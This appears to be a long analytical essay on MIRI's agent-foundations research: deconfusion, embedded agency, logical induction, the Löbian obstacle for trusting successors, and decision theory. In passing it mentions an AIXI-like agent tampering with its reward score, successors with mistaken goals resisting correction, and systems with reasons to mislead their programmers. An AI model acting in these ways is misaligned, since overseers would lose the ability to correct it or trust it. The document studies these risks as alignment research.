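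She makes this claim about the aiming problem as a whole. Her only claims about the cannonball and the tiny vectors are that her institute keeps getting stuck on them and hopes to be less confused afterwards. In terms of the four cases for HRAD, she uses the deconfusion case to defend the individual problems and presents alignment theory in general as the binding constraint.

Defenders of the dialogue thought that extra people would not help much, because conceptual work often has to be done in sequence. But one of them also said that somebody in Beth's position could hardly tell whether a solution to logical undiscreteness was four years away or twenty. That weakens Beth's claim, which depends on an estimate of how long the work will take.

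### Deconfusion

In MIRI's November 2018 research update, Soares called the kind of progress Beth wants "deconfusion", which means becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, like the best mathematicians of 1700, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. By twenty he understood this, though he was no better a mathematician than they had been, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had developed since 1700. In Cantor's arithmetic, 8 + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, but there is no general rule for subtracting ℵ₀, so one can't subtract it from both sides to get 8 = 0.

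The example also shows that deconfusion can pass from one person to another. MIRI's researchers would have to clear up enough confusion in time and get the result to the people building the first advanced AI, but they would not have to build it themselves.

Soares's other main example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many of its phenomena, guided by intuitions that he could record only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed Faraday's knowledge in mathematics that others could use. This shows the value of a formal theory, but it fits MIRI's situation imperfectly. Before Maxwell formalised the results, Faraday had spent years on experiments and built a simple electric motor. In 2014 nobody had comparable records of how smarter-than-human systems behave.

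Soares uses the Go program AlphaGo to illustrate confusion about alignment. AlphaGo seems to be in no danger of taking over the world, however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some alignment problems apparently begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is unclear what that means. It can't require an accurate picture of the world, since ancient people reasoned about reality without knowing any physics. Soares asks why a hunter-gatherer's muddled thoughts about a forest full of spirits count as a small model of reality when a chessboard does not. He cannot answer, and he suspects the question itself is confused. He therefore thinks people cannot yet state the alignment problem precisely, let alone solve it.

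The update states that solutions to agent-foundations problems do not directly show how to build an aligned AI. They are meant to give later developers a clear view of the task. Soares thinks safety requires this clarity, because the more powerful a system is, the more precisely people have to aim it, and present concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" cannot support such precision. He does not expect developers to be forced to improve them, since evolution produced human intelligence without any such concepts. The update also quotes Anna Salamon, then a member of MIRI's board, who thought that without much more deconfusion before the deadline, humanity seemed "kinda sunk".

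According to a footnote in MIRI's update, the requirement covers only the basic alignment issues involved in getting an AI to perform limited tasks. Soares sets aside the further requirements for an AI that would act on humanity's values by itself. So he was already aiming at something close to the bounded goal of a pivotal act.

Some confusions may also need less mathematics than MIRI supposed. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the update on LessWrong, where a reader named John Maxwell supported deconfusion but thought that MIRI was causing some of its own confusion. Machine-learning researchers use "optimization" for finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI's staff also used it for an agent's changing the world to suit its preferences, and Maxwell doubted that the two have much in common. If he was right, part of the difficulty in saying what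 it means to "train a system to optimize for X" comes from the word's two meanings, which people can distinguish without a theorem.

It is also hard to tell when deconfusion has succeeded. Soares concedes that for now people have to judge it mostly by abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. His historical examples don't have this problem because everyone knows how they ended. Researchers have also spent years on concepts that led nowhere, and in 2015 Soares named the aether and Aristotelian physics as directions early rocket theorists might have mistakenly thought promising.

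### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reorganised MIRI's problems around a single source of confusion, which is that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. The paper is based on a series of posts in four parts. Decision theory keeps its name from the 2014 agenda. Embedded world-models take in naturalised induction and logical uncertainty. Robust delegation includes trust in one's successors, and subsystem alignment concerns agents whose parts work against each other.

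The series ends with MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), which explains the motive without the rocket analogy. Demski and Garrabrant see evidence that something is wrong in the way the usual concepts of agency break down when applied to an agent inside its world. They think it "seems like a bad position to be in" if developers still have these concepts when they build powerful systems. In most cases they are not trying to connect a research problem to a specific failure. They do not imagine that future systems will fail by being "too Bayesian", or that anyone will write them in second-order logic.

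This is much milder than Demski's remark, also from 2018, that safety work seems fairly hopeless while people remain so confused about agency. The milder wording seems deliberate, since MIRI's post sets aside the long arguments over whether AI developers need particular conceptual insights to present the problems as intellectual puzzles. Demski and Garrabrant nevertheless say that curiosity is not the ultimate reason for the work. They recommend curiosity as a habit of mind because people who look only for practical results are tempted to base their early thinking on shaky premises. They report that most researchers on these topics want to understand the puzzles because they think confidence in future AI systems depends on it.

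### Problems that computing power would not solve

Anyone who aims to become less confused needs a way to locate the confusion. In 2015 MIRI published Soares's method, which is to ask what people still couldn't do if the task were far simpler.

Soares's test case is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. He observes that nobody knows how to write the program, even without having to worry about efficiency or human values.

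Suppose, by contrast, that an indestructible box shows pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a program much like AIXI could learn to answer very well by testing every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. People can write this program today, although they could never run it. The box has to be indestructible because an agent like AIXI would otherwise probably break it open and tamper with the score.

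The diamond problem has no score, so the program has to find the diamond's carbon atoms inside its own predictions, a problem the agenda called ontology identification. But the quiz program's hypotheses can't be inspected, and they predict only what the program will observe. More computing power doesn't change this, so Soares concludes that an idea is missing.

He therefore divides open problems in AI into those people could solve with unlimited computing power and those they could not solve even then. He thinks most AI research concerns the first type, and MIRI chose to work on the second. A solution would not be a program meant to be run. Claude Shannon described a perfect chess player 46 years before Deep Blue, by Soares's count, an example Soares and Fallenstein had already used. Deep Blue did not search the full tree of moves either, but its designers knew what they were approximating.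 Similarly, nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but someone who knows probability theory can look for places where a system assigns a probability of zero, because the system can never learn those things.

Soares acknowledges that his method rests on a controversial premise, that solving the problems it uncovers will be useful whatever design future AI has. He goes further in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. He thinks that creating a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as making diamond would complete a large share of alignment research, and he doubts that people can safely skip an insight this basic. But he also compares MIRI's approach to rockets, and grants that one might reach the Moon by space elevator. He calls knowing how to aim a "crucial prerequisite" in that post, but does not claim that MIRI's approach is the only way to learn it.

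Some readers wondered why a machine that turns everything into diamond would be progress, since it sounds like the disaster MIRI wanted to prevent. A reply below the post explains that only a small minority of the disasters MIRI's researchers feared involve an AI that reliably pursues a known but harmful goal. They thought people were more likely to fail earlier, for instance by not knowing how a system represents its goals, building a goal-directed system without realising it, or building one that stops being safe once it modifies itself.

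The best criticism of the method came from Jacob Cannell, in a comment on the LessWrong version of *MIRI's Approach*. He thought that assuming unlimited computing power might make the problem look harder than it is. A program that can predict the distant future in full detail has to assess an enormous number of branching possibilities, and defining a goal over all of them seems hopeless. Children start with a small model of the world and extend it along with their values. Cannell proposed to do the same with AI, by testing a population of perhaps a hundred childlike systems and passing on the safest designs as they became more intelligent. Another reader argued that a limited mind never has a single true model in which carbon atoms might go missing. It switches between rough and detailed models, and ordinary AI researchers would have to learn how to connect them anyway.

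Soares replied that a program can always leave spare computing power unused, and that the explosion of possibilities shows where people are still confused. He pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Their builders could have said that the world is too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which Soares thought made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. He expected more discoveries of this kind. He wrote that if he could ask a programmer from the future how an AI builds its picture of the world, he strongly expected the programmer to walk him through the algorithm. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields,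 such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were replacing them almost everywhere.

Since then, developers have built their most capable systems by training large neural networks, and they cannot explain in detail how these systems represent the world. Cannell was right about how capable AI would come about, and Soares's expectation looks mistaken. But this outcome does not refute Soares's case about safety. MIRI's post says it is dangerous to create a powerful system without understanding why it works, and developers do roughly that when they train a large neural network for a long time.

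### How much theory did real rockets need?

A reader of Soares's 2015 post compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers studying the safety of the Saturn V from what they knew of fire arrows. Another replied that MIRI was more like Chinese mathematicians working on calculus and gravity, which would have been difficult but much easier than engineering a Moon rocket centuries in advance. The history of rocketry partly supports this reply. Newton published his mechanics in 1687, and it was still the right theory for the Moon landing 282 years later.

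*An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a blog post by a writer then at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that knowledge of orbits was useful for the Moon landing but far from sufficient, and that many of the other problems were at least as hard. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, saw that gunpowder and the standard fuels held too little energy and proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Later chemists had to find mixtures that were powerful enough to lift a rocket but would not blow it up. Chemical theory narrowed the search, but they still had to test candidates in dangerous trials. One candidate, tetranitromethane, tended to blow off a few of the fingers of people who handled it. Chemists also tried fuels that carried their own oxygen in the same molecule, but mostly gave up on them because they exploded at random.

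The post then asks what somebody who had to reach the Moon would have lacked at various dates.

| Year | Already available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1400 | Early cannons | Adequate mathematics, physics and chemistry, and systematic science itself |
| 1800 | Newton's mechanics | Most of the chemistry and materials science, and a precise idea of what to look for |
| 1900 | Liquid oxygen and hydrogen, cheap aluminium | The chemistry of volatile fuels, a way to isolate titanium |
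| 1930 | Most of the basic science | A worked-out route to the Moon, stable and powerful fuels, heat shields |

By 1930 Newton's laws were a prerequisite but no longer a binding constraint. Further work on the foundations of mechanics would have brought the Moon hardly any closer, while a better fuel would have helped a great deal. Engineers did still need applied theory, and astrodynamics, which deals with the paths of spacecraft, only really began in the 1930s. In 1400, mathematics held people back along with nearly everything else. (The post's details on heat protection come from the Space Shuttle, which never went to the Moon, but Apollo capsules needed heat shields too.)

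Yudkowsky gave Beth's world the opposite history, in which vehicles come first and the theory of motion is missing. The dialogue therefore assumes, rather than shows, that theory is the scarce input. The assumption was partly right, because AI developers did build powerful systems before anyone had a theory of how they work. But the missing theory might be about how neural networks learn, which was not the subject of MIRI's 2014 agenda. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* concludes that theoretical alignment, engineering and the scientific study of neural networks are all reasonable to work on.

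Another objection is that rocket builders could have learned about space by sending things there. To some extent they did. The Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon in January 1959, and Luna 2 hit it that September. NASA's first six Ranger probes all failed. Yet the first attempt to land people succeeded, after years of easier missions on which failures could be tolerated. Beth never explains why her institute cannot rely on a similar series of attempts, and readers of the dialogue complained about this. MIRI's answer, which Yudkowsky and others have argued for elsewhere, is that a failed attempt with a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

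Critics then propose learning from systems only slightly more intelligent than people, kept behind strong security. Defenders reply that there is no reason to expect the lessons to hold for much more intelligent systems. Rocket engineers knew from theory that the same laws of motion applied to small and large rockets, so they knew that what they learned from small ones would carry over. Without a theory, AI developers have to do more tests to find out how far their results carry over. That may work while each system is only a little more capable than the last, but it is least reliable when capability jumps.

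### An unknown Moon

A complete theory of trajectories would get people less far in AI than in rocketry, because nobody can point to human values the way everyone in Beth's world can point to the Moon. MIRI's supporters answer that choosing a destination is a separate job. A text about MIRI's work on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, calls this job target selection and distinguishes it from alignment, which is knowing how to direct a system at any target at all. It places alignment at the "what is calculus?" stage. Beth likewise tells Alfonso that it is too early for a detailed map of the Moon.

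The diamond example shows that the two jobs are hard to separate. Rocket equations take the Moon's position as three numbers, but nobody knew how to express even diamond, about as simple as a goal can be, in terms of an AI's changing model of the world. In his exchange with Soares below *MIRI's Approach*, Cannell suggested that doing so might be as hard as the whole problem of making AI friendly. "Diamond" is a pattern in a human mind, he argued, so a programmer would have to transfer much of that mind's model of the world into the machine, and anyone who could do that might as well give it a better goal. If he was right, MIRI had not made the problem much easier by choosing a simple target.

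The analogy also makes MIRI's neglect of experiments hard to understand. Newton's laws are one of many mathematically possible sets of laws, and people could find out which set holds only by watching how things move. Johannes Kepler worked out the shapes of planetary orbits from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton built on Kepler. More data on cannonballs can only help someone studying motion. So if agent foundations resembled mechanics, its researchers should have welcomed every experiment on the AI systems of their day.

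A later version of the story is meant to fix this. In 1666, Isaac has a vague idea of what he calls fluxions. He sees them in the swing of a pendulum and in coffee, which cools faster when it is very hot. He fears that some fluxions will be dangerous to England. Other people start a profitable trade in coffee and pendulums and study those, but Isaac refuses to join them. He suspects that economies and beliefs are also fluxions, and that coffee is a small and peculiar example from which nobody can learn about the dangerous kinds. He shuts himself in his room to look for a general theory.

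Coffee here stands for present AI systems, and the story shows why someone might ignore them without being foolish. It also leaves open whether Isaac is right. His vague idea leads to differential equations in some universes, but in others it leads to nothing, or there is something to find but no general theory of it. The original dialogue left no such doubt, because every reader knows that calculus and gravity were there to discover.

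Isaac chooses theory because he has little time. If he had more, he would not mind studying one kind of fluxion after another, but since the danger is close, he prefers to gamble on a general theory, knowing that he will probably make no progress. This goes against the usual advice that people with less time should settle for weaker guarantees. His choice makes sense only if studying coffee would teach him almost nothing about the dangerous fluxions, because otherwise a short deadline would be a reason to study it.

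## What research on logical uncertainty was for

MIRI's gamble on general theory came closest to succeeding with logical uncertainty. Five of its researchers published a partial solution in September 2016, so we can compare what MIRI hoped to gain from a theory with what happened after it had part of one.

### A distant digit of pi

A program that calculates π could in principle reach digit number 10^1,000,000, but no real computer will ever have the time. Someone guessing whether that digit is a 7 should presumably give it a probability of about 1/10, which ordinary probability theory does not allow.

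Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show why with a nearer digit, the 87,653rd. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Suppose φ is true. It then follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so any statement at all implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Therefore

1 = Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ),

and φ has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1 and φ probability 0. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability perfectly must already know the digit. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950, half a century before MIRI existed.

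The standard argument for obeying these laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In mathematics this standard is too strict, because only a reasoner who knows all of mathematics is safe from every bookmaker who can calculate the answers. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit buys the ticket if the digit is a 7, making 90 cents, and otherwise sells one, making 10 cents.

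Yet a reasoner that must act before finishing a calculation needs some probability, and some probabilities are better than others. Suppose it buys tickets on a thousand distant digits of π, each paying $1 if its digit is a 7. About a tenth of them should pay, so at 50 cents each it spends $500 and gets back about $100, while at 10 cents each it roughly breaks even. (Nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but the known digits look that way.) The probability should also change as the calculation proceeds, rising to 1/5 if the reasoner learns that the digit is odd and going to 0 or 1 when it learns the digit. The philosopher Ian Hacking and others had proposed suspending the rule about implications until someone proves the implication, but this doesn't determine which probability to use in the meantime.

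### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book test. They ask only that a reasoner be safe from bookmakers who calculate reasonably fast, and only in the long run. Their definition has four ingredients:

- **Prices.** On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence φ of a formal language a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
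- **Proofs.** A slow theorem-prover produces a growing list of proved sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on.
- **Traders.** A trader places a set of orders Tₙ each day, which may depend on all the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
- **Net worth.** A world W is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A trader's holdings on day n have a value in each world that is still consistent with Dₙ.

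A trader exploits the reasoner if the set of all these values,

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is consistent with Dₙ },

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Its possible losses then stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains do not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem-prover proves the sentence on day 100, the trader never has more than $50 at risk, and it then gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep that price. It also cannot keep a price of 50 cents on sentences saying that a distant digit of π is, for example, 7. A trader could sell a share, wait until the theorem-prover settles the digit, and then sell another, gaining 40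 cents each time on average. If no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance, the price of the nth such sentence on day n must approach 10 cents.

Traders' orders must change continuously with prices because some sentences refer to their own price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise, the share is worth nothing. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at any price. If its orders change gradually, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. Given one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 50 cents.

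The paper's main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem-prover. To build one, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the efficient traders, give each a budget, and pool them in a single fund in which traders further down the list carry less weight. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the fund can make almost no money. The fund could exploit the prices if any trader on the list could, so prices that stop the fund also stop every trader.

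### What the criterion guarantees

A logical inductor's prices converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. The limiting prices, P∞, obey the laws of probability. The limiting price is 1 for every theorem, 0 for every contradiction, and strictly between 0 and 1 for any sentence that the axioms cannot settle.

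A machine can easily give every theorem probability 1 eventually, by starting everything at 0 and changing the number to 1 when it finds a proof. Recognising patterns before the proofs arrive is harder. If a program can quickly write down the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability given to φₙ on day n, approaches 1 even if the proof of φₙ takes far longer than n days to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims that he began to trust new ones he could not yet check.

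"Logical Induction" lists seventeen properties people have wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty, and logical inductors have twelve. They were designed for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation. The other ten followed, in the same way that much of probability theory follows from the single demand to avoid Dutch books. The paper presents this as evidence that the logical induction criterion captures part of good mathematical reasoning. It also reports that no method can have all seventeen. For example, no computable and eventually consistent reasoner can always become certain of a general law as it checks more and more of its instances.

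The guarantees do not cover how quickly prices converge. For any ε > 0, the price of a provable sentence φ eventually stays above 1 − ε, but no computable function f(φ, ε) can give a day by which this must have happened. If such a function existed, one could decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a positive whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not provable, its price converges to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of a theory rich enough to describe computations.

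The criterion also guarantees nothing about any particular date. It rules out only unlimited gains over unlimited time, so a reasoner could price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor, as long as its later prices were good.

Logical induction also does not explain how to make decisions. A person choosing between two plans thinks about the few facts the choice depends on, but a logical inductor has no way to direct its effort to those facts. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave it unclear how well it answers questions about impossible events, such as what would follow if a program gave an output it does not give. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

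*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction paper, mentions a limitation that may matter more for alignment. It calls the way the algorithm updates its beliefs "not very transparent" and leaves open whether there is a more principled account of the individual steps. MIRI wanted a theory of reasoning partly so that people could understand why a system believes what it does. Its idealised reasoner sets probabilities by balancing the bets of an ever-growing set of programs, which explains little about why it holds any one belief.

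### The Löbian obstacle

Logical uncertainty matters most for alignment when an AI has to decide whether to trust a more capable successor. The tiling-agents problem is to design an agent that can approve successors built on the same pattern as itself, generation after generation, much as one shape of tile can cover a floor. Even a very simple agent runs into difficulty:

1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action achieves its goal.
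2. It considers building a smarter successor that has the same goal and follows the same rule, using the same theory T.
3. It cannot simulate a smarter successor, so it knows only that the successor will take an action b if T proves "b achieves the goal".
4. To approve the successor, it must get from "T proves that b achieves the goal" to "b achieves the goal", whichever b the successor picks. If □φ stands for "T proves φ", the agent has to prove □φ → φ for each such sentence φ.
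5. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ itself. So the agent can trust T's proof of φ only where it could already have proved φ.

The agent must therefore check the successor's actions one by one again, which step 3 rules out. Adding a general rule that T's proofs are always right doesn't help. If T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1. Gödel's result about consistency is a special case, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent.

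An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and build T₂ and T₃ in the same way. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, and so on down to T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀. Each agent in the chain would have to accept less mathematics than the one before it, even though successors are supposed to be more capable.

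### Trust in a successor as a prerequisite

Among the problems connected with logical uncertainty, trust in a successor is the most plausible prerequisite for alignment, because a self-improving AI's effects depend on how well it judges its own modifications. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, which existing verification methods might keep within its rules of engagement, with an AI general that runs a whole war. The general's plans would be too varied and inventive for anyone to check in advance.

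Mistakes about successors are also harder to undo than other mistakes. A reasoner can correct a bad guess about a digit of π by calculating the digit, but a successor with mistaken goals will by default resist having them changed. Small risks also accumulate. In a made-up example, if an AI rewrites itself 100 times and each rewrite independently has a 99% chance of preserving its goals, the chance that the goals survive every rewrite is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To make the overall chance 99%, each rewrite would have to be about 99.99% reliable.

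This argument shows that a self-modifying AI has to judge its successors very well, but not that it has to do so by formal proof. Mathematicians cannot prove that their future reasoning will be sound, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, they manage to trust it fairly well most of the time. Soares and Fallenstein expected the objection that the obstacle comes from using formal logic. They answered that people use formal methods where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and that many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. They granted in a footnote that an agent reasoning perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors, but they wanted to check reasoning about successors separately because the stakes are high and human reasoning is fallible.

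Logical induction supports the hope that trust does not require proof. A logical inductor that works with ordinary arithmetic never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. But if arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1. It reaches this confidence inductively and can do the same for theories stronger than its own, which an agent that relies on proof cannot do. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones.

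A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, and it takes no actions. Its trust in its later beliefs therefore doesn't show that an agent with goals could build a successor that keeps those goals. A guarantee that holds only in the limit is also of little use to an agent deciding, perhaps once, whether to switch on a successor that it can't switch off.

The claim that trust in a successor is a prerequisite also depends on who builds the successors. If people design and train each new system, they have to judge it, and a theorem about how machines can trust themselves would help them only indirectly. The claim is also in tension with Soares and Fallenstein's rule against topics that people can safely hand over to an AI, because an AI that wants to achieve its goals would want its successors to share them, and so would want to solve this problem itself. The remaining danger is an AI that can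 build a successor before it can judge one, or that passes on the wrong goals perfectly.

### The purposes MIRI's researchers gave

The 2014 agenda contains the strongest early statement that a theory of logical uncertainty was required. Soares and Fallenstein call it "vitally important" that a smarter-than-human system reason reliably under logical uncertainty, and write that this requires a better theoretical understanding. They argue that almost everything such a system does involves this kind of reasoning, including predicting the effects of a plan, working out what a piece of software will do, and drawing conclusions from an observation.

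Soares and Fallenstein are right that logical uncertainty is common, but that alone does not make a theory of it necessary. The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from any position. A chess program that cannot search to the end of the game has to estimate that result, so it already deals with logical uncertainty, and programmers built such programs without a general theory. A theory could still be necessary for knowing whether a system reasons well in situations where nobody has tested it, which was Soares and Fallenstein's main concern.

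In 2017, Soares explained more exactly why MIRI worked on logical uncertainty. He wrote that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with logical as well as empirical uncertainty. He expected that people would need a broad understanding of how such a system reasons to make sure it worked towards the goals they intended. He said the work was not motivated by a concrete failure that MIRI thought likely if developers lacked the theory.

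He had specific dangers in mind, such as a system with reasons to mislead its programmers, or one whose goal matches theirs only while it is weak. But he expected basic theory to help with many of them at once, and did not assign one research problem to each. He also hoped that a good model of rational belief under logical uncertainty would be useful in machine learning the way justifications from Bayesian probability already were. Soares had given much the same account in 2015, before MIRI had logical induction, so it was not invented later to excuse a result with no practical use.

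In MIRI's 2018 research update, Soares writes that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics, though he did not consider this a full answer. He thought it was relevant to AI because AI systems might also use probabilities in mathematics. In the same update, Salamon recalls that MIRI's staff worked hard to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. They evidently thought it might help people build more capable AI. That concern fits a general theory of reasoning, and it supports the readers of the 2014 agenda who thought the topic had no special connection to alignment.

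### What changed after 2016

The 2014 agenda suggested that the lack of a theory of logical uncertainty was holding back naturalised induction and decision theory. If so, both topics should have advanced faster once MIRI had a partial theory. MIRI rated its own progress from 1 to 5 each year and also published what it had expected for that year, which allows a rough check.

| Topic | Expected, 2015–2017 | Achieved, 2015–2017 |
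|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Value specification | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

Decision theory had the same rating after logical induction as before. The rating for the category that includes naturalised induction fell to 2 in 2017, as MIRI had expected, so the earlier success did not lead to another of the same size. Only Vingean reflection did much better than expected, which would make sense if better ideas about logical uncertainty helped researchers think about trust in successors. However, the ratings do not show the cause, and a year or two is a short time for one piece of theory to affect another.

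MIRI's estimate of how hard alignment is does not seem to have fallen much after the logical induction result in 2016. In 2018 Soares listed logical induction among MIRI's past successes at deconfusion, as a reason to think MIRI could clear up further confusions, but he was still confused about how to aim an AI at a task. Salamon's warning about humanity's chances also dates from 2018. Daniel Dewey of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, knew of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty when he wrote in 2017 that HRAD had only about a 10% chance of being very helpful.

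Logical induction could not directly change the design of working AI systems because the algorithm is far too slow to use, but it may have influenced MIRI's later designs. By 2018 the institute was looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks through repeated small adjustments. Soares told people who were not excited by logical inductors that this work probably would not excite them either. He did not expect the new algorithms to classify pictures of cats any time soon, and MIRI had no near-term plans to publish the technical details.

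Soares also reports progress on tiling agents in the 2018 update, saying that he stumbled across a solution to the original version of the problem while working on other research. If MIRI had seen that problem as the obstacle to safe AI, one would expect the solution to be the main news. Soares instead treats it as one might treat a useful exercise. He mentions it in a single sentence, as an example of unexpected links between lines of research, and promises a paper "eventually" because he was no longer spending much time on papers. Since the original problem was idealised, his solution could also leave open how a trained AI that proves nothing before it acts should decide whether a successor will keep its goals.

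## What research on decision theory was for

An AI that designs its own successor uses its current decision rule to choose the successor's. This was one reason some people at MIRI (the Singularity Institute until 2013) thought humans should get decision theory right before anyone built a self-improving AI. The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows what could go wrong.

### The dilemma in numbers

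Suppose a program plays one round against an exact copy of itself, and neither can see the other's move. Each cell gives the program's winnings first and the copy's second.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program cooperates** | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| **Program defects** | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause. The program's move has no effect on the copy's move, so a causal reasoner gives the copy some fixed probability p of cooperating and calculates

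EU(cooperate) = 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p,

EU(defect) = 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. The program therefore defects, the copy does the same calculation, and each wins $1.

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in a 2017 paper, an agent chooses by comparing what would follow from each possible result of its own calculation. When a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, both players carry out the same calculation. If it returns "cooperate", each wins $3, and if it returns "defect", each wins $1, so the program cooperates. Neither player influences the other, just as two identical calculators give the same answer to a sum without being connected.

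The copy does not have to be perfect. If the other program shares enough of the calculation to make the same move with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q dollars and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q dollars. Cooperating is better whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71%. When q is 98%, cooperating is worth $2.94 and defecting is worth $1.08. Two programs can also match for other reasons, but functional decision theory does not count those matches. The older evidential decision theory counts any correlation, because it evaluates an action by the outcome an agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action.

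Nobody has fully defined the functional rule, because nobody has worked out what "if the agent did a" means for a deterministic program. Benson-Tilsen's *Desiderata for decision theory* lists this question as a key open problem. It describes two earlier theories of the same kind, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, as significant progress but "underspecified".

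### How a causal reasoner would rewrite itself

Suppose the causal program learns on Monday that someone will copy it on Tuesday and make the two play on Wednesday. If it rewrites its own code on Monday, the copy will have the new code too. The rewrite therefore causes both players' moves, so by causal reasoning the program should adopt a new rule that cooperates with copies made from then on.

If someone had already copied the program the previous Friday, nothing the program does on Monday can change that copy, so it keeps defecting against it. The Friday copy may rewrite itself too, but it reasons the same way about the original, so each still wins $1. The rule such a program adopts is usually called "son of CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory.

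| When the copy was made | Causal program, never rewritten | Son of CDT | Functional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the date of the rewrite | $1 | $1 | $3 |
| After the date of the rewrite | $1 | $3 | $3 |

The date matters even though the older copy may be just as similar as the newer one. Bensinger gave a human example in the comments on Shlegeris's November 2019 post *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. Someone adopts son of CDT at age 20 and later wants to vote as a bloc with people who think as she does. She relies on similarities that come from a summer they spent together after her twentieth birthday, but ignores those from the summer before it or from growing up together.

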